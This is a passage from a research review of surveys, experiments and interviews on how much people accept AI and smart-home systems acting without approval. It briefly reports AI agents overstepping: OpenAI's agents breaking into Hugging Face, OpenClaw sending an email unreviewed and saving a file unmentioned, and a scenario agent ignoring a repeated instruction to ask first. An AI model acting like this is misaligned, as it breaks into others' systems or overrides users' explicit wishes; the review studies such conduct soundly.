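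These readers are probably more enthusiastic about gadgets than the public is, which makes their refusals more striking. But people with strong views are the most likely to vote, and the poll ran alongside articles about how such access could go wrong. Horne doesn't say how many people voted. He published the results in September 2026, but most readers had voted in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Full access to a computer is also a much bigger permission than control of a thermostat.

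### From advice to action

The Harris Poll, an American research company, surveyed 3,222 adults in the United States, Britain, Brazil and India in June 2026 for *The Algorithmic Aisle* (2026). Overall, 73% were comfortable with AI reminding them to restock a household product, but 57% were comfortable with AI reordering it automatically. 76% were comfortable with AI suggesting a cheaper alternative, but 57% with AI switching them to one.

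Yet 79% also said they would not want AI to switch their household products without asking first. If Harris asked everyone both questions, at least 36% of people were comfortable with automatic switching and also did not want it. People tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them, and these two favor opposite views, since one mentions a lower price and the other mentions not being asked.

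The format of the question made even more difference, because many people will tolerate a service that they would not choose. In Britain, 38% were comfortable with automatic reordering, and in India 79% were. When Harris also asked people to choose the one role they would most like AI to have in their shopping, 5% in Britain, 11% in India, 8% in the United States and 7% in Brazil chose making routine decisions automatically.

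AI that makes routine decisions with the user's approval was also unpopular, chosen by only 7% in Britain and 9% in the United States. Far more people wanted AI to narrow down the options and leave the choice to them (25% and 24%), or wanted no AI in their shopping at all (38% and 27%). An approval prompt would satisfy people who want to be asked, but not those who would rather do the shopping themselves.

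A local news report from New York State, *Poll finds shoppers want approval before AI reorders household goods* (2026), notes that Harris did not publish each country's sample size or a margin of error. Small differences between countries therefore mean little, but the 41-point gap between Britain and India is too wide to be sampling error.

Respondents are more cautious about larger purchases, payments and decisions about people's lives. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries by the consultancy Accenture. It found that 74% would give an agent a specific task, such as returning a pair of shoes, and 32% would let it choose what to buy within limits if they approved the choice before payment. Only 9% would let it choose and buy by itself.

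The kind of purchase mattered much less than whether the AI needed approval. Willingness to allow fully autonomous buying was 7.0% for travel, 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies, and 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. Wright and colleagues also report that 74% would sooner trust an AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 9%, and it illustrates how a comparison that favors AI can raise reported trust in it.

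In another Harris survey, which the marketing company Quad presented, 39% of Americans trusted AI agents with everyday purchases and about a third were comfortable using them for larger ones. The size of the purchase therefore seems to have made little difference. The survey covered 2,180 adults in early February 2026, according to the retail trade magazine Chain Store Age. Trust was lower in YouGov's December 2025 poll of Americans, where about 20% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers trusted AI to place an order. Yet 66% of the boomers trusted it to compare prices, against 51% of Generation Z. Older people therefore distinguished more sharply between letting AI compare prices and letting it buy, rather than being more suspicious of it in general.

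*Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, from the market research company Forrester, reports an April survey of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an AI agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Setting such limits is much like configuring a rule, so for most people a rule was not enough where money was involved.

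Some of Forrester's respondents were comfortable with an agent filling their cart but not with it paying. Similarly, Kingfisher found that 38% were happy for AI to add suggestions to their basket, but only 28% were happy for it to buy. Removing an item from a basket is easier than returning a purchase, which fits the idea that people judge an action partly by how easily they can undo it. But buying also spends their money, and none of these surveys tested the same action with and without an easy override.

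Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide, unsupervised, who should get a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who should go first for a medical procedure. More would let AI assist with such decisions, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% thought AI should have no part in them.

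Even here, the wording of the question affected the results. In YouGov's June poll, 25% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they got a mortgage or loan. That was more than twice the Rutgers figure for loans a few weeks later. YouGov asked how willing people were, so hesitant respondents could answer "probably", whereas the Rutgers survey let them choose a supporting role for AI instead of a final decision.

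| Task | Survey | Accept AI that advises or assists | Accept AI that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the home | EY, 23 markets | 50% | 30% |
| Shopping for household items | EY, 23 markets | 46% | 19% |
| Making investment decisions | EY, 23 markets | 53% | 14% |
| Finding a cheaper household product | The Harris Poll, four countries | 76% | 57% |
| Restocking a household product | The Harris Poll, four countries | 73% | 57% |
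| Recommending or buying products | Kingfisher, UK | 58% | 28% |
| Hiring | Rutgers, US | 34% | under 10% |

In every row, fewer people accept AI acting than AI advising, but the rows aren't directly comparable. EY's respondents picked one option for each task, so the two shares cannot overlap. Harris's and Kingfisher's respondents could accept both, which raises the numbers. Comparing 57% for restocking with 30% for security might suggest that people are about twice as willing to let AI restock household goods as to let it handle security, but EY's own figure for household shopping is 19%.

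The commercial sponsors also have an interest in these results. EY, Accenture and Prophet advise companies on adopting AI, and Kingfisher sells through AI recommendations. Their percentages may be accurate, but the sponsors chose the questions and which answers to headline. Kingfisher, for example, could have headlined the 72% instead.

### Questions about the home

Few polls cover smart-home devices specifically, and the older ones are out of date. Harris surveyed 2,072 American adults in June 2023, before assistants built on language models reached most homes. The Harris Poll's *AI Nation* reports that 60% were at least somewhat comfortable controlling smart-home devices by voice, and 56% were comfortable with virtual assistants controlling them. Harris listed the second figure as an example of AI acting independently, but many respondents may have pictured Alexa turning on a lamp when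 told to, which would explain why the two figures are so close.

Companies that study the smart-home market ask about AI in the home in detail, usually for paying clients. Parks Associates (2026), for example, sells research on whether people want a conversational assistant to control their home and whether they would pay $10 a month for one. Independent researchers have surveyed ownership of smart-home devices, as Pew Research Center (2026) did with 5,119 American adults, but seldom ask whether people would let them act alone.

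The most direct survey question comes from Germany. In June and July 2026, the research arm of Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, interviewed 1,159 people aged 16 and over by telephone. Bitkom's head, Rohleder (2026), reports in *Smart Home 2026* that 24% would like AI to control smart-home devices by itself, while 40% were frightened of giving up control to AI in the smart home and 38% feared losing control of their home.

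The answers conflict here too. Some 32% said they would like to live in a house that AI controlled completely, more than the share who wanted AI to control the devices. Complete AI control of a house may have sounded like a luxury rather than a loss of control. Most people (63%) also agreed that AI could make household energy use more efficient, so they could see a benefit of AI control without wanting it.

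Two years earlier, the association had asked 1,193 people a softer question, also by telephone. Rohleder (2024), in *Smart Home 2024*, reports that 70% could imagine using AI-controlled heating, such as AI automatically setting a comfortable temperature. Lights that AI switched on according to their behaviour, a form of learned automation, were imaginable to 66%, and 51% could imagine AI judging when to turn on the alarm. Only 17% could not imagine using AI-controlled devices at all.

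The 2024 and 2026 surveys measured different things, and the drop from 70% to 24% is too steep to read as a change in opinion. In 2024 people only had to find the idea conceivable, and each example came with a stated benefit. In 2026 they had to want it, with no particular device or benefit mentioned. A maker could therefore quote the older survey as evidence that the public is ready for heating that adjusts itself, and a critic could quote the newer one as evidence against this.

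Another German survey shows how much enthusiasm depends on who asks and how. *Smart Home* (2025), by Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, a foundation that studies social trends, reports that 12% of 2,000 adults wanted to live in a smart home that used digital technology for comfort, safety and saving energy. The market research company GfK surveyed them online. The 12% is less than half the share who told the industry association a year later that they would like a house run entirely by AI.

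In the association's 2026 survey, 24% wanted AI to control their devices and 40% were frightened of giving it control, so at least 36% neither wanted the technology nor found it frightening. Some of them may be among the 27% who said that AI had no place in their home, and others may see no use for it.

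## Experiments that vary how much the system does alone

People who tell a pollster that AI should never act without approval may be worried about mistakes, about being watched, or about not being asked. Experiments can separate these worries. Researchers describe or build versions of a product that differ in how much they do on their own, then compare how people respond. They have done this with phone services, vacuum cleaners, heating software and, most recently, AI agents. None of these experiments tested a working smart home, so the closest evidence comes from people who only read about one.

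### Less control, but a better service

Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey's 2003 experiment, *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?*, compared three kinds of mobile-phone service. With personalisation, people chose the settings themselves. With passive context-awareness, the phone notified them that their situation had changed and let them decide how to respond. With active context-awareness, the phone responded by itself, for example by going silent when its owner walked into a lecture.

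Participants felt less in control with either kind of context-aware service than when they chose their own settings, but they still preferred the context-aware services. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a good deal of autonomy from software as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control. They also warned, in a passage quoted in Nova's (2007) blog post *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, that people who liked the active services at first "might become frustrated by their perceived lack of control" and turn them off. A household could similarly enjoy an automated lighting system at first and later disable it.

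Consumers seemed more suspicious of household machines in the same year. In *Honey, have you seen our hamster?*, Rijsdijk and Hultink (2003) studied how people judged domestic products that work by themselves. Their later paper, *How Today's Consumers Perceive Tomorrow's Smart Products* (2009), summarises the result. The more a product did alone, the harder people thought it would be to understand and use, and the more likely they thought it was to malfunction, but they also saw more advantage in it.

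Rijsdijk and Hultink measured this in their 2009 paper with a *conjoint study*, in which people rate many combinations of features so that researchers can estimate what each feature contributes. They posted questionnaires to members of a consumer panel, and 84 people returned usable answers about a washing machine, lawnmower or vacuum cleaner. Each person judged a kind of product that their household already owned. Participants received eight cards describing machines that differed in whether they worked by themselves, learned over time and reacted to their surroundings. They ranked the cards on one quality at a time, such as risk, and then scored each card from 1 to 7.

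People saw more advantage in products that worked by themselves, by 1.40 points, but also more risk, by 2.05 points. The risk was mainly that the machine would do its job badly. Perceived risk rose by 1.19 points for the washing machine, 2.35 for the lawnmower and 2.60 for the vacuum cleaner. A washing machine already runs unsupervised and stays in place, whereas a vacuum cleaner that roams the house can run into things. This time people did not expect the autonomous machines to be any more complicated.

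Learning raised perceived risk by less (1.21 points). Its perceived advantage varied widely by product, at 2.27 points for the washing machine, 0.72 for the vacuum cleaner and a statistically negligible 0.34 for the lawnmower. Rijsdijk and Hultink suspected that people saw little point in a mower that learned to cut grass more efficiently, because it works outdoors and gets in nobody's way. Some indifference to smart products comes from seeing little benefit in them, and giving owners more control would not change that.

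The two lines of research conflict less than they seem. Barkhuus and Dey asked which service people preferred, so participants had to weigh usefulness against control. Rijsdijk and Hultink measured advantage and risk separately and did not ask whether anybody wanted the product. A person who expects a robot vacuum cleaner to be both handier and more likely to fail may or may not buy it. Ranking eight cards also encourages people to spread out their scores, so the differences may be larger than those a shopper would notice in a store.

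### A button on the heating

The experiment closest to the family's November evening is in Schweitzer and Van den Hende's *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March* (2016). They first checked whether people bring up control without being asked about it. They described to 134 people a device that would record their diet, exercise and blood values and suggest what to buy and eat, then asked them to list its advantages and disadvantages. People listed 280 advantages and 197 disadvantages, and 73 of the disadvantages (37%) concerned dependence on the device or the loss of their own judgement. One person feared "stultification because you no longer think for yourself."

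Schweitzer and Van den Hende then recruited 274 adults, with an average age of 44, through a market research agency and asked them to judge heating software. Everyone read that the software used their online calendar, the weather forecast and their heating habits. In one version, the software learned that the resident left at eight on workdays, lowered the heating to 17°C by itself, and began warming the house to 21°C when the resident was 20 minutes from home. In the other, the software described this plan first, and the resident could press "OK" or "decline".

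On a scale from 1 to 7, people's wish to have the software averaged 3.15 without the button and 4.04 with it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for two extra sentences in a product description. The button also lowered what Schweitzer and Van den Hende call *perceived disempowerment* by 0.93 points. They measured this with statements such as "This product makes decisions that I would prefer to make myself", adapted to the heating software. By their estimate, the drop in disempowerment accounted for about half of the extra interest. Some of the rest may have come from the second description being more concrete about what the software would do.

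Unlike the approval prompts in most discussions of AI agents, the button let users approve a pattern once, before the software adopted it. After that, the heating ran without further prompts. By pressing "OK", the father whose thermostat had detected his half-past-five habit would turn learned automation into a configured rule.

Even with the approval button, the average rose only from mild reluctance to indifference, the midpoint of the scale, so something other than the loss of control must have held many people back. The descriptions gave no price, and people with a simple timer may have seen no need for anything more advanced.

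The benefit also went mainly to people who do not usually seek out new technology. The button raised their interest by an estimated 0.89 points by making them feel less disempowered. Among people who like to be first with new gadgets, the estimated increase was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero, and they slightly preferred the version that acted without asking. A company that tests its prompts on early customers could therefore conclude that nobody wants them and lose the more cautious buyers it needs next.

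An earlier experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern with 54 students and two music apps. One app identified a song the user had heard and offered it for sale. The other downloaded five new songs a month, chosen based on what the user listened to. The students wanted the second app less (2.97 against 3.88 out of 7) and found it more disempowering (4.24 against 2.18). This is weaker evidence because the apps did different jobs, and the students may have had more use for the first.

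Fell and colleagues (2015), in *Public acceptability of domestic demand-side response in Great Britain*, ran an online experiment with 2,002 British people who paid energy bills. It compared electricity tariffs designed to move demand away from busy times. Some tariffs changed the price and relied on households to respond. Another let an outside company control the heating remotely within tight limits, with an override. On those terms, many people found remote control acceptable in principle, and the group as a whole favoured it over the tariffs that only changed the price.

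The alternative people were offered probably explains part of this result. Under a tariff with changing prices, the household has to notice the price, decide what to do and turn something down itself. Schweitzer and Van den Hende compared automatic heating with the same heating plus a button, while Fell and colleagues compared it with doing this work by hand. People may value a decision less when making it every day is tedious. The limits and the override also restricted what the company could do, so the result does not extend to remote control without those protections. People who accept a tariff in a questionnaire may also not sign up for it.

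### Asking only when something is at stake

If approving an agent's actions reassures people, an agent that asks before every action should reassure them most. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* with 450 Americans recruited online. A working agent built on a language model took part in a group chat on each person's behalf, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a discussion of travel plans with relatives. Software also played the colleagues and relatives. Participants had earlier supplied real information about themselves, including some they did not want the others to know.

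Zhang and colleagues varied who decided what to send. One agent held every message until the participant approved or edited it. Another sent everything while the participant watched but could not intervene. A third sent messages by itself but stopped for approval when a separate model flagged a message as containing something sensitive. The researchers also varied whether the agent had all of the participant's information, only the parts the participant was willing to share, or none.

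People whose agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message, by 0.48 points. They also reported lower privacy concern (by 0.79) and higher trust (by 0.49). People whose agent always asked did not differ significantly from people whose agent never asked in privacy concern, trust or willingness to use it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that constantly having to give approval tires people and pushes responsibility onto them. That is plausible, but they did not measure fatigue, and each session lasted only 12 to 15 minutes. Another possible explanation is that when an agent stops at a private detail, seeing that it can recognise one reassures people as much as getting to decide.

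Selective asking may also help people catch problems, although the evidence for this is thin. Of those whose agent stopped only for sensitive messages, 68% correctly noticed when private information had leaked, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who only watched. With at most about 150 people in each group, the six-point gap could easily be chance. It is more certain that many people missed leaks under every arrangement, so an approval prompt protects residents only if they read it properly.

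The agent's level of autonomy affected trust more than willingness to use the agent. Zhang and colleagues found no significant overall difference in willingness between the agent that asked selectively and the one that always asked. What the agent could see had a clearer effect. Willingness was 1.10 points higher, and privacy concern 1.39 points lower, among people whose agent could see only what they were willing to share than among those whose agent could see everything. This fits Nissenbaum's emphasis on where information goes better than it fits an account based only on who decides.

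To copy the selective design, a smart home would need to recognise which actions matter, and to whom. The detector in the experiment had a narrower task and still missed 61 sensitive messages, roughly one in six of the sensitive ones among the 2,250 the agents wrote. It raised only three false alarms.

### Actions that leave the house

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a small study, gives a better idea of which actions people want to approve. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used such an agent. They completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

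| Task | How successful it was | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline among mixed files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommending one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

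OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this in their comments. Their wish to be asked was nearly two points higher for the email than for any other task, a gap too large to be explained by the small sample.

Pochampally and colleagues had classed the email as a moderate-stakes task and the assignment check as a high-stakes one, because a student who submits the wrong file may lose marks. Yet people wanted to be asked for approval least for the assignment check. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to be asked, and that it probably matters whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. In the assignment check, the agent only reported which file looked final, and the student still had to submit it, whereas the agent sent the email to another person itself.

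Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted at all without authorisation, even though it did the job competently. The ratings only partly support this. Students also rated the email the least successful task, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the writing. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email came second, when an agent sending something by itself was still new to them. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email also differed from the other tasks in several ways at once.

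The students had asked for the email to be sent, so OpenClaw was not acting unprompted by this report's definitions. Even so, one said it should have stopped for a review, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. If people want a final check on an email they requested, they will probably want one at least as much before software orders groceries or messages a neighbour unprompted. Switching off a hall light is different, because anyone can switch it back on and no one outside the house has to know.

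When OpenClaw planned the schedule, it also saved a copy in the student's folder without mentioning it. The file was harmless but caused surprise, and 8 of the 20 commented on it, though they liked the schedule. This resembles an agent acting silently in a home. A short report afterwards would have dealt with the surprise, but it would not have helped with the email, which had already been sent.

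Even so, none of the students was unwilling to use the agent afterwards. Eighteen rated it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. Their unease did limit what they would hand over. Nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones. The most common request, from 15 students, was for better previews.

### After one unauthorised action

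Another experiment suggests that reporting an action is not always enough. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 30 students and professionals familiar with language models written scenarios, including four logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. In one log, a person taking a language class tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, it asks. On day 4, after the person has repeated the instruction, it adds a 15-minute session and a reminder without asking, and immediately tells the person. The session doesn't clash with anything.

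Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was correct throughout, but trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when it switched from the level of initiative the person wanted to the wrong one. Trust rose by 1.27 when it switched from the wrong level to the right one. In logs where the agent acted at the wrong level once, between two days at the right level, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant said there was no "major harm in the end" but trusted the agent less for ignoring the request.

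Participants also trusted the agent less when, in another log, it kept asking for approval after the person had told it to go ahead, though they forgave this more readily. Oh and colleagues had them choose between an agent that did the work perfectly at the wrong level of initiative and one that made small omissions at the right level. When the person had required approval, 68.3% chose the agent that asked, despite its omissions. When the person had told the agent to act freely, only 15.0% chose the agent that did so but made omissions, and the rest preferred complete work with an unnecessary question.

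So people put up with an unneeded question to get better work, but most would not accept an unauthorised action for the same benefit. This is some evidence for *d*, the term missing from Horvitz's rule. It stands for the loss people feel when software acts without asking, even if it acts correctly. In the calendar example, one of three phrases was left untranslated, so the experiment shows only that *d* can outweigh a small flaw.

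The fall of 1.86 points probably exaggerates the effect of a typical thermostat, because the agent broke an explicit, repeated instruction. Most residents have never told their heating whether to ask before acting, and those who turned on Alexa's automatic Hunches have told it to act without asking. The participants were also judging on behalf of an imaginary person. They chose the obedient agent about as often when the instruction differed from their own preference (90.6%) as when it matched (85.7%), which suggests they were judging whether the agent did as it was told.

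The finding about recovery may matter more for a smart home. If trust returns slowly after a lapse, a system that is right 29 evenings out of 30 could leave its owner permanently wary. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction with a real agent. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose agent had failed to flag a sensitive message reported trust 0.58 points lower than others. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether a month without errors restores trust.

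### Choosing the moment

Oh and colleagues also varied when the agent worked. In three scenarios, such as exporting a video on a laptop, the agent could either prepare something extra immediately, which slowed the person's main task, or do it overnight. Participants accepted the immediate help in 26.7% of cases, even though it was correct, and the overnight help in 97.8%, even though it would need correcting in the morning.

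Participants preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time even when immediate help threatened no deadline and took only ten minutes to review, so competition for the laptop was not the only reason. Overnight work avoids interrupting people but also keeps them from intervening. One participant wanted the agent to work while they were awake so they could correct it if it went the wrong way.

Some household jobs can be moved in the same way. A dishwasher can run at two in the morning, and a robot vacuum cleaner can wait until a phone call ends. Heating is much less flexible, because warming a house after everybody has gone to bed is of little use. The scenarios involved computer work, so they did not include noise, comfort or other people in the room.

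Those social matters come up when a smart speaker talks first. In *May I Interrupt?*, Reicherts and colleagues (2021) asked 47 people in an online survey to rate eight scenarios in which a speaker started the conversation. The ratings were more positive than the controversy around such devices would suggest, but people also raised privacy, their say in what happened, and interruptions to activity in the room. In *Understanding Circumstances for Desired Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants*, Zargham and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people using storyboards of everyday situations. Many welcomed a speaker that spoke up about something urgent or critical, but they worried about one that broke into a conversation, intruded or took decisions away from them.

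Both studies concern speech, the mildest form of initiative, and some people still found it intrusive. Approval prompts can intrude too, since a speaker that asks "Shall I turn the heating down?" during dinner interrupts the residents even as it gives them a choice. Reviewing earlier work in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that people generally value assistants that take the initiative, but when busy prefer a subtle cue or one that asks permission, such as a soft chime. A phone message is less disruptive than a voice in the room, but easier to miss.

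### Imagined homes and short acquaintance

Across experiments on very different products, people objected less to an action when they could undo it, when it affected nobody else, and when it came at a convenient time. They wanted to be asked about some actions and not others. But all these results come from people who had known the system for only minutes, or only from a description.

Brief contact could bias the findings in either direction. Reading about a prompt takes almost no effort, and Schweitzer and Van den Hende's participants never had to press the button, let alone while cooking. Over a year, the prompts might become a nuisance and people might care less about approving actions. But nobody in that experiment came home to a cold house because the software had misread a calendar, and someone who had might want the button much more.

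The choice of participants probably affected the results too. The students who used OpenClaw were all computer scientists, and the people who judged the week-long logs were familiar with language models. Schweitzer and Van den Hende found that people keen on new technology gained little from being able to approve actions, so samples like these may understate how much the general public wants to be asked. Pochampally and colleagues make a similar point about their own students and regard their results as conservative. Even this group wanted to check an email before it went out.

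In each experiment, participants also decided only for themselves. None of the experiments measured how bystanders feel, so an average of owners' responses alone may miss the people most likely to object.

Most importantly for smart homes, the outcomes were ratings. A score of 4.04 for wanting some heating software doesn't establish that people would pay for it, and a fall in trust doesn't establish that they would unplug a device. The ratings can be used to rank designs, as when the version with the button did better than the version without, but not to estimate how many households would refuse either one.

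Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of longer studies by simulating people. Xuan and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants in ten published studies of assistants, and report that the simulations reproduced the main conclusions. This could be a cheap way to test a design before recruiting anybody. But the simulations are a poor guide to how residents would react to something new, because the models may have been trained on the original studies or similar ones. Simulated residents also don't experience discomfort, such as a cold bedroom, or get tired of being asked.

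## Interviews on control, privacy and who decides in a household

In the experiments, one person was in charge of one system and gave ratings on a scale. Interviews let people explain their objections in their own words, and researchers can also talk to children, cleaners and relatives who live or work with somebody else's settings. Interviews with twelve or thirty people can show that an objection exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Most researchers also recruited people who already lived or worked with smart devices, so their samples leave out anyone who was too uneasy to buy one.

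### "Unless you want it"

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel observed that people can seldom list the expectations that govern ordinary life, and notice them only when something violates them. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) used this idea to find out what people expect of a home that runs itself. In two workshops of about 75 minutes, they showed 32 people slides about a man called Donald. In the first version, his house keeps the temperature right, restocks the fridge and cuts the energy bill. In the second, the windows open for no apparent reason, the house spends his money on things he doesn't want, the lights go off while he is using them, and his old car disappears because the house has sent it for recycling.

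People liked the idea at first and dismissed Donald's troubles as faults that engineers would eventually fix. They became more doubtful when they imagined the system in their own homes. One participant would not want windows opening while the house was empty, however hot it was, and others mentioned traffic noise and bees. This objection would remain even if the windows worked perfectly and a display explained the system's reasoning, because people understood the action and still thought it wrong for the situation.

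One participant, whom the researchers call Sam, said that a house should not adjust settings or turn off lights "unless you want it". Nilsson and colleagues treat this as something people expect of autonomous systems generally. But Sam was defending such systems, and had just complained that Donald's house was unrealistically stupid. The phrase is ambiguous, since a house could meet the condition either by asking or by guessing correctly. Another participant, David, would have been happy with windows that opened whenever he would have opened them himself. On that view, better software would remove much of the unease. Sally, who was harder to satisfy, imagined a scheme that automatically replaced a favourite possession with the latest model, and disliked having the new one forced on her.

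Participants also wanted to know whose interests the house was serving. John suspected that if it ordered a spare part for the washing machine, it might pick a brand that suited the manufacturer. An approval prompt would not settle this, because a resident who approves the part may never learn that a better one exists. Participants did not want long technical explanations, and were content not to understand a gas boiler as long as the thermostat was simple. But they expected to be told what the house was doing, why and for whom, before or while it acted, because a report afterwards, like the one Donald got about his car, came too late.

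Participants also saw complications with an off switch. Paul described a car that refuses to start if its owner has been drinking, which seems sensible but could keep someone who is bleeding to death from getting to hospital. John replied that nobody should be able to switch a car off at 70 miles an hour. Claire preferred a sliding scale for how much the machine does.

Twenty of the participants worked at the researchers' university and came for free pizza. The other 12 were attending the 2016 Mozilla Festival and volunteered because the topic interested them. The group included many designers, IT professionals and academics. Everyone saw the alarming slides just before the discussion, and seeing them probably prompted some of the complaints. But the complaints about bees, shopping bags and embarrassing remarks in front of visitors came from the participants' own lives.

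### Interference for one person, independence for another

For *Strangers in the Room* (2020), Seymour, Binns and colleagues first asked 120 British owners of smart devices what made the devices smart. They drew eight features from the answers, including learning, sensing and *delegation* (carrying out tasks on the user's behalf). They then interviewed 15 people for 30 to 45 minutes each. Interviewees placed cards naming the features beside pictures of devices and said whether adding or removing a card would ease their concerns.

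Interviewees had opposite reactions to delegating tasks to devices. One man feared that handing tasks to Alexa would restrict what he ate and watched. A woman said she liked having to make some effort, and found it strange that a device should be able to call or message someone. But another interviewee described a friend whose mother has early-onset dementia. At eleven one night, a door sensor alerted the friend that her mother had left the door open, so she could ask a neighbour to shut it.

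Seymour and colleagues explain the difference using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's two ideas of liberty. A fridge that chooses dinner reduces negative liberty, which is freedom from interference. The door sensor may increase positive liberty, the ability to take control of one's own life, for a woman who could not otherwise live alone. A device's effect on someone's freedom therefore depends partly on what that person could do without it, so an automatic lock that would insult one resident could allow another to stay in her own home.

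However, the evidence that these devices help older people stay independent is mostly second-hand. The interviewee was talking about a friend's mother, and none of the 15 participants was over 64. Participants worried that parents would use smart devices to control teenagers, yet they were most willing to accept the devices for elderly relatives. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that participants gave little thought to older people's own concerns. The sensor that helped the mother also sent her daughter information about her, and there is no record of what the mother thought of that.

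*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research finding that older people are increasingly open to AI agents that could make up for declines in problem-solving and other mental abilities. They also want to be able to switch an agent off and to oversee what it shares, particularly with healthcare providers. The paper draws on *relational autonomy*, the idea that people can act autonomously by delegating a task to someone who carries out their decision. By this reasoning, a woman who asks software to lock her doors every night is acting on her own decision. This would not apply if her daughter had installed the lock without consulting her, even though the lock would work the same way.

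The same tension arises between parents and children. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 and analysed posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. They describe what they call *monitored independence*, in which a child can be further from a parent because the parent can watch remotely and step in. A smartwatch gave a child room to move about but was difficult to wear. Cameras reassured mothers, but children resisted them.

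For a child who is sensitive to sound or light, or who depends on a predictable routine, a device meant to help can cause distress if its output is too intense or nobody can tell what it is doing. Xiang and colleagues found that the technology's value depended less on how much it automated than on whether the family could adjust, understand and manage it. The mothers did a lot of this work, including translating a child's expressions into commands a smart speaker would recognise. The researchers say that five cases cannot show how common these experiences are among families with autistic children, and they did not interview the children.

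### What heating has to know

A timer can lower the heating at half past eight without any information about the household. Heating that lowers itself when the last person leaves needs much more information, and the interviews suggest which parts of this bother people.

A heating system that responds when the last person leaves has to monitor the home continuously, because it cannot know in advance when that will happen. It collects motion sensor readings and phone locations day and night, including the many hours when the heating needs no change. In Seymour and colleagues' interviews, simple motion and occupancy sensors caused the least concern, and cameras that might recognise faces caused much more. One man accepted a camera that could detect a person, but thought it "a bit freaky" if it could tell who. Heating only requires detecting that someone is home, unless it is supposed to keep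 the house warm for the family but not for the cleaner.

Next, the system has to infer from these readings that the house is empty. People were happy for a heating system to learn from how they adjusted the temperature, but they were less comfortable when a device learned from information they had not meant to give it. One interviewee did not want a fridge to "judge" what he ate.

To warm the house before people return, the system has to record when they usually come home. A few months of these records can show someone's working hours, holidays and nights away. If the software runs on the maker's servers, the records leave the house. When Seymour and colleagues asked which feature people would remove to ease their worries, many reached for the card marked "connected" and then hesitated, because without it the device would lose what made it worth having. Some suggested letting devices communicate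 only inside the home. A participant in Nilsson and colleagues' workshops wanted homes to have their own servers, which would send out only the data that others need.

Finally, the helpful action reveals what the system has inferred. If the app keeps a history, the account holder can see when the last person went out, so a parent might learn that a teenager who had promised to stay in had left. Conversely, one interviewee imagined controlling her lights remotely so that her parents would think she was home. Asking before acting would not stop such information from reaching the wrong person, which is the concern of contextual integrity.

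Privacy and accuracy can also conflict. One of Seymour and colleagues' interviewees said that a system ordering his food would either get it wrong or "know far more about me than you would like it to". Horvitz's rule for when software should act depends on how likely the software is to be right, and a heating system can raise that likelihood by observing more. Residents who complain about mistakes and residents who complain about being watched may therefore want opposite changes to the same thermostat. A simple hub could avoid some of this conflict by turning the heating down after an hour without movement and storing nothing, but it would waste an hour's gas and leave the house cold when everyone gets back.

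### One resident's rule, another's surprise

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, interviewed 46 parents and children from 21 Taiwanese families, spending two and a half to three hours in each home. Fathers more often set up the technology, while mothers more often reminded people to switch things off and adjusted settings that didn't suit. Ten fathers had put the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms on an automatic schedule.

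In one family, the air conditioning switched off at a fixed time, and within five minutes the daughter noticed and began to cry. Her mother adjusted the timing to fit when the girl woke. Someone had configured this automation, but the girl hadn't, so to her it was no different from an unprompted action.

Another father, an engineer and smart-home enthusiast whom the researchers call Brandon, scheduled the air conditioning for a daughter who fell asleep at a different time each night. The automation gave his wife, Ashley, a new job, because she had to wait until the girl was asleep and then start the shut-off timer by hand. It also made her lapses easier to see, because if she forgot, Brandon would find the machine running the next morning and message her about it.

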